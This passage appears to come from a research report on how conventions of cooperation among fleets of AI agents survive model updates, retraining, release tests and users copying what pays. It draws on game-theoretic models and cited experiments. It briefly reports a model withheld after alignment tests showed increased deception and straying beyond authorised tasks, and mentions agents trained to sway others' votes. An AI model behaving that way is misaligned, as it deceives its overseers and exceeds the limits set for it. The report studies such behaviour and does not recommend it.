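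The calculation covers the first collapse but not any later recovery. This is reasonable at x = 3 if no model makes up more than two thirds of the fleet, because no single update can then restore sharing. If updates to one model can both end and restore sharing, cooperation may collapse and recover repeatedly.

A good record is weak evidence that c is low. If sharing has survived 50 updates, operators can rule out only a collapse risk above about 6 per cent per update, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 updates without a collapse. Operators therefore cannot establish that a convention is safe by waiting. They would have to test updates on copies of the fleet, where a collapse does no harm.

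The formula also assumes that c is known. Suppose an operator thinks it equally likely that updates never end sharing and that each update has a 4 per cent chance of ending it. The average risk for the first update is again 2 per cent, but the chance that sharing survives 50 updates is 56 per cent instead of 36. If sharing survives the first few updates, the harmless case becomes more likely and the estimated risk of the next update falls, whereas a known risk would stay the same.

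### Rolling out an update in stages

An operator who controls the whole fleet can make a common update less abrupt by updating a few agents at a time. Suppose 100 agents share at x = 3, and the operator updates them in five stages of 20. Newly updated agents start as Guards, perhaps because they have lost their memories. The outcome depends on how many return to sharing before the next stage.

| Guards that return to sharing between stages | Sharers after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Result |
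|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 80 | 80 | Sharing survives |
| Three quarters | 80 | 75 | About 74 | Sharing survives |
| Half | 80 | 70 | 65 | Collapse after stage 3 |
| None | 80 | 60 | – | Collapse after stage 2 |

If all the newcomers adapt in time, the number of Sharers never falls below 80, and the operator could even update 33 agents at a time. Updating all 100 at once would leave no Sharers for the newcomers to adapt to.

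More generally, if each stage adds s Guards and a fraction r of all current Guards return to sharing before the next, the number of Guards after a stage approaches s/r. Sharing is safe if s/r is at most 33, so about 60 per cent of the Guards must return each time with stages of 20, or about 30 per cent with stages of ten. An operator can compensate for slow adaptation with smaller stages or longer pauses.

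If newcomers never adapt, smaller stages only postpone the collapse, which comes after the fourth stage of ten agents instead of the second stage of 20. Smaller stages are still useful because the operator can notice the problem and stop. After the first stage of 20, the 80 old agents still share, and the operator only needs to notice that the newcomers don't.

The size of the stages can determine whether newcomers adapt. Suppose the new model shares only if it expects at least 90 per cent of the others to share. If the operator updates 20 agents at a time, a newcomer finds that about 81 per cent of the others share, so it keeps guarding, and the second stage ends the convention. With stages of five, a newcomer finds that about 96 per cent share and starts to share too, so the operator can update the whole fleet without a collapse. The resulting fleet is more fragile, though, as in the earlier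 example with an 80 per cent threshold.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested a very mild kind of replacement. Their population of 24 players began with two copies of each of ten scripted strategies, two of GPT-4o mini and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of five phases, every player played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other player, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Strategies with higher scores then gained copies. In every phase of one tournament, the researchers also put back a single player that moved at random, so that selection could not eliminate it.

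Payne and Alloui-Cros measured instability by how much the numbers of each strategy changed from one phase to the next. It was 1.578 in the tournament where one agent at a time was repeatedly replaced, and 1.819 in the comparable tournament without these replacements. They conclude that swapping one agent at a time is a mild disturbance. Both language models also cooperated almost as often as before, Gemini in 84.4 per cent of its moves (down from 85.2) and GPT-4o mini in 87.3 per cent (down from 87.6).

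The lower instability score is weak evidence that replacement stabilises a population. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the population with replacement did not change between the last two phases. If one player had switched strategy between those phases, the population's score would have been 1.93, higher than that of the other population. The newcomer was also a random player rather than an updated model, and it made up only about 4 per cent of the population. The result fits the prediction that small, separate changes do little harm, but the researchers did not test what happens when a third of the players change together.

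An operator's freedom to switch agents to a new model in stages depends on the developer's schedule. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its general models, unless it must act faster for safety or legal reasons, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for Claude models, which spreads the changes out a little.

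Automatic upgrades leave less time to stage a change. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on its cloud to start on 9 March 2026, with the deployments retiring on 31 March. Five evenly spaced stages within those 22 days would be four or five days apart. Agents with 100 interactions a day might adapt between stages, but agents with ten a day probably would not.

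When many companies' assistants use the same service, no operator controls all of them. One company may update its assistants slowly while others switch theirs on the same day. If 34 users with one assistant each accept the same automatic upgrade, each user changes only one assistant, but together they can end sharing.

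## What does the theory predict when mutations have a direction?

Updates may turn Sharers into Guards more or less often than the reverse. A fleet of Sharers can only mutate towards guarding, and a fleet of Guards only towards sharing, so a bias in direction means that the two conventions have different mutation rates. The theorems of Young and of Mailath and colleagues assume that the rate ε is the same in both.

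In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the mutation rate differ from state to state and required only that every rate go to zero. They proved that a suitable choice of rates can then produce any long-run distribution that was possible without mutations. In Share-or-Guard with x below 4, a fleet without mutations can stay in all-share or all-guard for ever. As the mutation rates go to zero, the long-run share of time the fleet spends in all-share can therefore approach any value from 0 to 100 per cent, with the rest spent in all-guard. The theory predicts one particular convention only if there are limits on how the rates vary between states.

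### How much rarer must the harmful mutations be?

In Bergin and Lipman's example, two agents who both play strategy 1 get 8 each, and two who both play strategy 2 get 6 each. If they differ, the one playing 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Strategy 1 is the best response when more than three fifths of the others play it. If everyone plays 1, two fifths of the population must therefore mutate to leave that convention. If everyone plays 2, three fifths must mutate. With equal mutation rates, the population ends up with everyone playing 2, the worse convention.

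Suppose that agents mutate at rate ε in the basin of all-2 but only at rate ε^α in the basin of all-1. In a population of N, the chance of leaving all-2 is of order ε^(0.6N), and the chance of leaving all-1 is of order ε^(0.4αN). For a large population, the better convention, all-1, wins if α is above 3/2. Its basin is still smaller, but it is "deeper" because the mutations that lead out of it are less likely.

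In the Share-or-Guard game with 100 agents and x = 3, it takes 34 mutations to end sharing and 67 to restore it, so α must exceed 67/34, or about 1.97, for sharing to prevail most of the time. If Guards mutate at 1 per cent a week, Sharers must mutate about 90 times less often. If Guards mutate at 10 per cent a week, about ten times less often is enough.

A constant factor between the two mutation rates does not change which convention is selected in the limit of rare mutations. Suppose Sharers always mutate 20 times less often than Guards. The ratio of time spent sharing to time spent guarding is then roughly 20³⁴ε³³, which goes to zero with ε. But the limit can be a poor guide to a real fleet. If Guards mutate at 10 per cent a week, this fleet spends about 4 billion times as long sharing as guarding, whereas at 1 per cent it spends more than 10²² times as long guarding as sharing.

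### Why a small bias matters more under copying

When agents copy one another, a single mutation can overturn either convention, so both exit rates are proportional to ε. The ratio of the exit rates therefore doesn't depend on ε, but it does depend on any factor by which the two mutation rates differ. Fudenberg and Imhof point out that best-response models differ in this respect.

For ten agents at x = 1 and β = 0.1, equal mutation rates give odds of 1.35 to 1 in favour of sharing. If mutations towards guarding are twice as frequent as those towards sharing, the odds become about 1.5 to 1 in favour of guarding, and in the long run the fleet spends 40 per cent of its time in all-share instead of 57 per cent. The next table shows the bias against the favoured convention needed to make the odds even.

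| | x = 1, bias towards guarding | x = 3, bias towards sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, β = 0.1 | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 10 agents, β = 1 | 20 times | 1,100 times |
| 100 agents, β = 0.1 | 120 times | 180 times |

A slight bias in retraining can therefore decide the outcome in a small fleet with weak selection, but a large fleet can withstand a much stronger bias.

Fudenberg and Imhof's example with three strategies shows the same effect of group size. With equal mutation rates, a group of ten spends 6 per cent of its time in the second convention. If players of that strategy become 100 times less likely to mutate, the share rises to 87 per cent. In a group of 50, the same change raises it from practically zero to only 0.4 per cent. In both groups, the change multiplies the second convention's weight relative to the others by 100. In the tree formula, every tree that leads to another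 convention contains exactly one arrow out of the second, which becomes 100 times rarer, while trees that lead to the second contain no such arrow and keep their weight.

### Where do mutations come from?

Bergin and Lipman concluded that researchers need a model of why mutations occur before they can say which rates are reasonable. Several such models exist, and they favour different conventions in Share-or-Guard.

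| Cause of mutations | Favoured at x = 3 | Favoured at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the same rate everywhere | Guarding | Sharing |
| Mistakes that are rarer when they cost more | Guarding | Sharing |
| Experiments that are more common when payoffs are low | Sharing, if the rates differ enough | Sharing |
| Deliberate attempts to reach a better convention | Sharing | Sharing |

#### Costly mistakes

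Logit choice is the usual model of mistakes whose probability depends on how much payoff they lose. An agent picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures how noisy the choice is. At x = 3, an agent loses 1 by guarding among Sharers and 2 by sharing among Guards. If η is such that agents mistakenly guard among Sharers 1 per cent of the time, they mistakenly share among Guards only 0.01 per cent of the time.

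Guarding is then harder to end than sharing, because ending it takes more mistakes and each mistake is less likely. A rough measure of a convention's resistance is the number of mistakes needed to end it multiplied by a weight per mistake, which is higher for less likely mistakes. At x = 3 this gives 34 × 1 = 34 for sharing and 67 × 2 = 134 for guarding. At x = 1 sharing is more resistant, with 61 × 3 = 183 compared with 41 × 2 = 82 for guarding.

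van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, show that this must happen in every symmetric coordination game with two strategies. Because a lone deviant loses more in the risk-dominant convention, any theory in which costlier mistakes are rarer makes its basin deeper as well as larger. They propose that agents can avoid mistakes by making an effort, and that avoiding them completely would take infinite effort. An agent then reduces its mistakes until a further reduction would take more effort than it is worth.

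With one of their effort functions, the probability of a mistake is δ/(δ + loss), where δ is the weight of effort relative to payoffs. Suppose an agent who makes a mistake chooses by coin flip. At x = 3 the average loss is 0.5 for a Sharer and 1 for a Guard, so at δ = 0.01 a Sharer makes mistakes about 2 per cent of the time and a Guard about 1 per cent. As δ goes to zero, the ratio of these rates stays at about two. A constant factor does not affect selection under best responses, so the standard results still hold.

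Their defence is weaker when the two sides of a game have different payoffs, because one side may lose very little by deviating from the risk-dominant convention. van Damme and Weibull construct an example in which that side's mistakes overturn the usual prediction, but the example requires an artificial effort function. Ille objects in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* that if mistakes depend on what is at stake, they remain common wherever the two strategies have similar payoffs. When the basins are of roughly equal size, the population may then stay near a mixture of the two strategies and never settle on a convention.

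A fleet may also contain agents with different response rules. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) shows that mixing such rules does not change which convention is selected if each rule has a certain asymmetry in favour of the same convention. One requirement is that an agent be at least as likely to deviate towards that convention when everyone plays the rival as to deviate away from it when everyone plays it. Logit choice and best response with uniform mistakes both have this asymmetry in favour of the risk-dominant convention, so a mix of the two selects the same convention as either alone. The result does not cover agents that mutate mainly when they are doing badly.

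#### Experiments when payoffs are low

In Bergin and Lipman's game, agents in the better convention already get the highest payoff, so they have little reason to experiment, while agents in the worse one might hope to find something better. This is the natural argument for a bias that protects cooperation, but it doesn't determine how large the bias is.

For example, suppose an agent's mutation rate is ε raised to half its current payoff. The rate is ε in all-guard, where agents earn 2, and ε² in all-share, where they earn 4. Then α is 2, which is just enough for sharing to win at x = 3 with 100 agents. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the game's incentives unchanged, but the exponents become 1.5 and 2.5 and α falls to 5/3, so guarding wins. The prediction therefore depends on exactly how satisfaction reduces experimentation, which cannot be worked out from the payoffs alone.

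Agents may also experiment less as they gain experience. Bergin and Lipman cite Lawrence Blume's finding that several long-run outcomes are possible if the mutation rate in a state falls quickly with each visit to it. States that the population happens to visit often early on then become harder to leave.

#### Deliberate deviation

*Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) assumes that agents deviate on purpose, and only towards conventions that would benefit them if others followed. In Share-or-Guard, every agent prefers all-share to all-guard, so Guards sometimes try sharing but Sharers never try guarding. A fleet that reaches all-share therefore stays there at any x below 4. Reaching all-share can still take extremely long, because at x = 3, 67 of 100 Guards have to try sharing at the same time.

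Their own model covers the harder case of two groups that want different things. A member of one group meets a member of the other, and neither gets anything unless they agree on the same contract.

| Contract | First group gets | Second group gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 20 |
| C | 36 | 1 |

Suppose that everyone uses A. Under random mistakes, the easiest move to B starts with the second group, even though the change hurts that group. Once about 29 per cent of its members offer B by accident, members of the first group do better by accepting B, since 12 × 0.29 is roughly 5 × 0.71. Under deliberate deviation, the first group has to demand B, and the second group gives in only when three quarters of the first group refuse anything else.

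Random mistakes select B, while deliberate deviation selects A, the contract with the highest product of the two payoffs (300, compared with 240 for B and 36 for C). Under deliberate deviation, the group that wants a change drives it, but the resulting payoffs can be far from equal. When the groups differ in size, deliberate deviation also favours the smaller one, because chance is more likely to push the share of deviants above the critical level in a small group.

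Combining deliberate deviation with logit choice changes the result again. Hwang, Lim and colleagues show in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* that this combination selects the contract under which the worse-off group does best. People with low payoffs have little to lose by demanding more, so a convention that leaves one group poor is easy to overturn. This criterion selects B, where the worse-off group gets 12, compared with 5 under A and 1 under C.

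### Mistakes in the laboratory

Experiments with people have tested which of these descriptions is closest to real behaviour. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had 240 participants play a coordination game in populations of 20. Each population had two groups. Everyone wanted to match the others' actions, but the groups preferred different actions. After each of 200 rounds, participants saw how many people had chosen each action.

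More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round, and the deviations from best response had a clear direction. In one of the three games, when the first group's preferred action was the best response, members of that group deviated about 2 per cent of the time and members of the other group 21 per cent. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current state. The deviations were also far from independent, since participants who had deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, while those who had not did so only 3 or 4 per cent of the time.

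In the pooled data, participants deviated less often when the best response had a higher payoff, while the payoff from deviating made no clear difference. Under logit choice both payoffs should matter, so this result better fits the idea that people experiment when payoffs are low. But the evidence is not strong, because when the three games are analysed separately, only one shows a clear effect of the best response's payoff.

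In the experiment mentioned earlier, people deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, which is closer to logit choice. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, ran this experiment on networks and, in contrast to Lim and Neary, found little sign that deviations cluster in time. Participants did not know the structure of the network or other people's payoffs, which may have given them less opportunity to signal. Their deviation rates also varied with the payoffs they had received, in a way that suggests trial and error.

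Both experiments offered only two actions, so a participant could deviate in only one direction at a time. Hwang and colleagues gave participants more options, including asking for less than the best response. The researchers could interpret 83 per cent of deviations as deliberate attempts to get more. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* describes an experiment in which experienced participants coordinated on the convention with the higher payoff, even though the other convention was risk-dominant. Their reactions to deviations from an established convention also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant convention.

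These results give some support to the idea that people who know what they stand to gain are biased towards better conventions. Language models may have biases that don't depend on payoffs. In the naming game, Llama agents abandoned one name about ten times as often as the other, although both had the same payoff.

### Two retraining policies

Operators can influence the bias by choosing when to retrain. Suppose ten agents play best responses at x = 3. Sharing ends if four of them become Guards in the same week, and it returns if seven Guards become Sharers. Retraining sometimes switches an agent to the other strategy, but if too few agents switch to change the fleet's convention, they switch back by the following week.

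Under a calendar policy, operators retrain at the same pace whatever the results, so each agent has a 10 per cent chance of switching in any week. Under a results policy, they retrain mainly when agents do badly. The chance is still 10 per cent in all-guard, where agents earn 2, but only 1 per cent in all-share, where they earn 4. The last two rows of the table apply the same tenfold difference to a fleet whose users copy one another, assuming mutations are rare enough for the fixation formula to apply.

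| | Calendar policy | Results policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before sharing ends | 78 weeks | About 500,000 weeks |
| Average time before guarding ends | About 110,000 weeks | About 110,000 weeks |
| Long-run time sharing, best responses | 0.07% | 82% |
| Long-run time sharing, copying with β = 0.1 | 33% | 83% |
| Long-run time sharing, copying with β = 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The results policy makes a good convention last much longer but does not shorten a bad one, so its value depends on whether the fleet is already sharing when the policy begins. It also fails to rescue cooperation when users very consistently copy more successful agents, as they do at β = 1.

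If a developer releases models on a regular schedule, operators who adopt every release follow something close to the calendar policy. They can move towards the results policy by keeping the old model while their agents do well, until the developer retires it.

The effect of retraining also depends on how operators define a poor result. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents share at x = 3. Sharing earns 3.2 on average and guarding 2.8, so the fleet would return to full sharing if left alone. But suppose each agent meets one partner and the operator retrains every agent that earned less than 1. Guards always earn at least 2, so only Sharers could be retrained. About 16 Sharers would meet a Guard and earn nothing. If retraining turned all of them into Guards, only 64 Sharers would remain, fewer than the 67 needed to sustain sharing. Judging agents by their average over many meetings would avoid this.

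Problems outside the fleet can also cause poor results. If the shared service breaks down for a day, every assistant does badly, and a policy of retraining after poor results would update many of them at once. Operators could reduce this risk by ignoring results from known outages and by retraining in stages. The retraining policy also protects any convention that scores well on the operator's measure, including one in which sellers keep prices high together.

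## Which way do training goals and user choice push AI agents?

Operators decide when to adopt a new model, but developers decide what to train it for and whether to release it, and users decide which set-ups to keep. Each of these decisions can push a fleet towards sharing or guarding. In the theory, such a push may act as selection, if its direction depends on which behaviour currently has the higher payoff, or as a bias in mutation, if it does not. At x = 3, selection moves a fleet with 80 Sharers towards sharing and a fleet with 50 towards guarding. A training goal that makes new models warier of strangers would add Guards to both fleets, so it acts as a biased mutation.

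### Cooperation before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it to be a useful assistant. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how this second stage, post-training, affects cooperation. They compared three versions of each of seven openly released models: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds, averaged over four payoff levels.

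| Game | Cooperating means | Base model | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contributing to a pool that everyone shares | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | Taking little | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Paying so that others gain | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer | Paying for a benefit that one volunteer can secure for all | 76% | 47% | 40% |
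| Assurance | Joining a project that pays only if enough players join | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Post-training lowered cooperation in all five games, but by far the least in the assurance game, the closest of the five to Share-or-Guard. At x = 2, Share-or-Guard is a two-player assurance game, because a Guard gets 2 from any partner while a Sharer gets 4 or nothing, depending on the partner. In the donation game, keeping one's money earns more in any single round. Post-training may therefore reduce cooperation less where cooperating is the best reply to cooperation than where defecting always earns more in a single round.

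Some of the drop may also have occurred because the post-trained models responded more to incentives. The base models donated about 54 per cent of the time at every payoff level, which looks a lot like guessing. In the public goods game, the base models' cooperation fell by only three points as contributing became more costly, compared with about ten for the post-trained versions.

A longer memory widened the gap between base models and trained ones. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by an average of 1 point among base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a model cooperates less after a partner defects, and the partner then responds in kind. If deployed agents behave similarly, an update could make cooperation more fragile in a fleet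 with long records than in one with short records.

Later training can also raise cooperation. One of the seven models, Nemotron-Cascade, went through several more training stages, and one that taught it to follow instructions made it more cooperative in both one-shot and repeated games. It remained sensitive to a longer history.

The evidence on training models to reason before they answer is mixed too. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play a public goods game in which each received 20 tokens per round. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But o3-mini contributed more when set to reason harder, averaging 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens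 at its low, medium and high settings. These comparisons are between different models or between settings of one model, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not reasoning is switched on.

### Rewards and training partners

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to a high reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from several families in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. All the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had started out more cooperative.

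In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then each propose how to divide some coins. In each round the coins are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Which player values them more varies between rounds, so both do best over time if the coins always go to that player. The table shows the row agent's average payoff per round after three kinds of training.

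| | Partner trained on joint reward | Partner trained on own reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on joint reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Trained on own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Rewarding agents for the sum of both payoffs makes them cooperate, but greedy agents can then exploit them. The choice between the two types is a prisoner's dilemma, since a greedy agent earns more against either type of partner. Users choosing the agent that earns them more would therefore tend to undo the cooperation that the developer trained in.

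Advantage Alignment trains agents to reciprocate. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the agent's average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its own advantage, whereas this method uses

own advantage + c × partner's advantage × sum of own recent advantages,

where c is a weight and older rounds count for less. Suppose that c is 1 and that a generous offer costs the agent 2 and brings its partner 3. If the agent has recently done well, with a sum of +1, the total is −2 + 3 = 1 and training strengthens generosity. If the sum is −1, the total is −5 and training weakens it.

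With this method, cooperation becomes a convention that can resist greedy agents. Going by the payoffs in the table, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment earns more than a greedy one once about 10 per cent of its partners are trained the same way. An unconditional cooperator among such agents earns less than they do, because they partly exploit it. That should help prevent the drift that undermines tit-for-tat. The payoffs are averages over eight training runs that varied a good deal, so the 10 per cent figure is rough.

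The training isn't fully reliable. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also lead to cooperation if the training partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, much simpler than language models, in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. The agents learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent whom it was facing.

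Weis and colleagues trace this result to extortion. An agent that faces many unknown partners has to work out during the game how to respond to each. This makes it exploitable, because a partner can reward and punish it until it cooperates on unfair terms. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training reinforces the change. But a variety of partners may not be enough on its own. Piche and colleagues also trained agents against a store of their own earlier versions, and all the agents trained without Advantage Alignment still became greedy.

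*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper by Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), argues that the usual way of training AI doesn't teach models to cooperate. Developers train models with fixed text and fixed reward models and measure progress with fixed tests, none of which respond to what the model does. Once deployed, a model interacts with people, institutions and other AI systems that do respond. If it exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, they adapt and the pattern disappears. These interactions can usually settle into several stable outcomes, and this training doesn't teach a model to help reach a good one.

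Models may, however, absorb cooperative habits from human writing and from the demonstrations used in training. Huynh and colleagues found models that contributed their share by default. But these habits may not survive further training, since the models that Piche and colleagues trained lost theirs. Their result also shows that training with other agents is not enough for cooperation, because the reward matters too. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports a similar effect of reward in games with hidden roles, where agents learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that influence.

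In the fleet, all these training goals act as biased mutation. Selection may take place during training, but the finished model arrives with its tendencies regardless of which behavior succeeds in the fleet at the time. If the model also reacts differently to the same history, the update changes the response rule and therefore the basins of attraction.

### Retraining on the fleet's own records

If developers train new models on records of how the old ones performed, the direction can depend on the existing fleet. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, ICML 2026) models an AI system that its developer repeatedly retrains on interactions with users. The users and the AI have the same interests, but the users' prompts only partly reveal what they want. The users also adapt to the system, and the developer always retrains it to do what looks best in the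 data so far, without trying alternatives to learn more.

In every version of the problem, the system has a positive probability of settling on a poor outcome because it has explored too little. In some versions, it also ends up in a worse state than the one it started from.

Similar failures are easy to produce in Share-or-Guard, although it is a different model. Suppose x = 3 and a developer trains every agent's next model to choose whichever strategy earned more in the latest records.

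| Fleet before retraining | Average earned by sharing | Average earned by guarding | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Sharers, 20 Guards | 3.19 | 2.81 | All share |
| 60 Sharers, 40 Guards | 2.38 | 2.61 | All guard |
| All guard, but share by mistake 1% of the time | 0.04 | 2.01 | All guard |

In the second row, the average payoff falls from 2.47 to 2, even though each agent switches to the strategy with the better record. In the third row, the records contain hardly any meetings between two Sharers, so the developer never sees that sharing could yield a payoff of 4. More data of the same kind would not help.

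Like selection, this retraining pushes the fleet towards sharing when the level of sharing is above the usual threshold and towards guarding when it is below. It doesn't change the basins of attraction, but it moves the whole fleet to all sharing or all guarding in a single step. An operator who wanted to correct a temporary dip in sharing would have to do so before the next retraining.

Earlier theory found problems with retraining that ignores how people respond. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds that simple retraining can give poor results when deploying a model changes the data that developers later collect. In *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024), users choose among several services that retrain on the usage they attract. Retraining only on the latest usage works poorly in this setting, so the services in the paper keep a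 memory of earlier usage. A developer of assistants could similarly keep records from when the fleet still shared.

### Release tests as a filter

A developer may also decide not to release an update. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

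If the model had been released, every agent switched to it would have received the same update. The test removed this possible mutation before it reached any fleet. Release tests therefore select among candidate models, but within a fleet they bias mutation, because they affect which updates arrive regardless of which behavior does best there.

For example, suppose a whole fleet runs on one model. One candidate update in ten would turn a sharing fleet into Guards, and one in ten would turn a guarding fleet into Sharers. A test blocks 80 per cent of the updates that would end sharing and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those that would restore it. The chance that an update ends sharing falls to 2 per cent, while the chance that one restores it falls only to 9.5 per cent. In the long run, the fleet spends 83 per cent of its time sharing, compared with 50 per cent without the test.

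The same filter helps much less when single agents change independently and users copy one another. It makes mutations towards sharing almost five times as common as mutations towards guarding. At x = 3 and β = 0.1, this bias is more than enough for even odds in a fleet of ten agents, which requires a twofold bias, but far too small in a fleet of 100, which requires a 180-fold bias.

The filter works only if the test predicts how agents behave together. The behaviour reported for GPT-6.1 Astra concerns how an agent treats the people it works for, and an agent could be honest and obedient while guarding capacity for its user. A test of cooperation can also mislead if it involves only a single choice. In the public goods game, Liu and colleagues found that model versions with preference or reward training cooperated 8.6 points more often in one-shot decisions than earlier versions trained only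 on demonstrations, but 0.8 points less often in repeated play. In the volunteer game, the later versions cooperated 2.7 points more often in one-shot decisions and 7.3 points less often in repeated play, and the difference shifted in this direction for all seven models. A developer relying on one-shot tests would have judged the later versions more cooperative in both games.

Tests with small groups can also miss problems that appear in larger ones. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted their assistant to act either in the group's interest or in the user's own. In one game, players harvested from a stock that regrows unless they take too much. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, groups of four did well whatever the mix of instructions, but groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every player had group-minded instructions.

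If agents commit to strategies written as code, developers can inspect the code before release. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right in about 88 per cent of cases, and in 84 per cent after they replaced all the meaningful names in the code.

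This is a useful check for unprovoked defection, but tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both pass it. A fleet's ability to repel defectors depends on which of the two strategies its agents use, so a release test should also include partners that defect. To test the fleet as well as the model, developers could place the candidate among agents running on older and rival models, vary its share, and measure how many defectors it takes to end cooperation.

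### Users who copy what pays

Copying between users counts as selection in the theory, because a user judges a set-up by its payoff in the current fleet. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who copied peers with higher payoffs and could choose between Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each assistant used a strategy that its model had written in advance for its Collective or Selfish instructions. They ran each version of the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations. The next table gives averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

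| | Public goods | Collective risk | Regrowing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Mutations between the Selfish and Collective attitudes were equally common in both directions, so without selection about half the users would be Collective on average. In groups of 64, copying pushed the Collective share far below half in all three games. A Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common set-up in the public goods game, with 65 per cent of users, and in the collective risk game, with 80 per cent.

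Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to competition between groups. If half the users are Collective, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four consists only of Collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. A group of 64 almost never consists only of Collective users. In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to contribute. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but 3 per cent in a group of 64, so the net loss on each unit contributed nearly doubles. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

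The mutation rate in this simulation is too high for the rare-mutation formula, at about 16 times the scale for 512 agents. (Each user makes one comparison per generation, so a rate per generation is also a rate per review.) This rate counts only mutations in the set-up and leaves out variation from copying. A user who copies a peer's set-up gets a newly drawn strategy for it, which may behave differently from the peer's.

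The simulated populations therefore kept fluctuating around a mixture rather than becoming uniform. The percentages in the table describe this mixture, not the share of time a fleet would spend in each convention if mutations were rare.

The direction of the result held in further tests. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference, and stronger selection generally reduced the Collective share further. The model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any user preference besides payoff, which would probably slow the copying without reversing it. A shared service with thousands of assistants resembles the groups of 64 more than the groups of four, because no assistant can tell which others are taking too much.

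User choice pushed the other way in two-player games. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, the source of the older figures in Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. These are the average payoffs per round for strategies that GPT-4o wrote in response to a direct request:

| | Partner is aggressive | Partner is cooperative |
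|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

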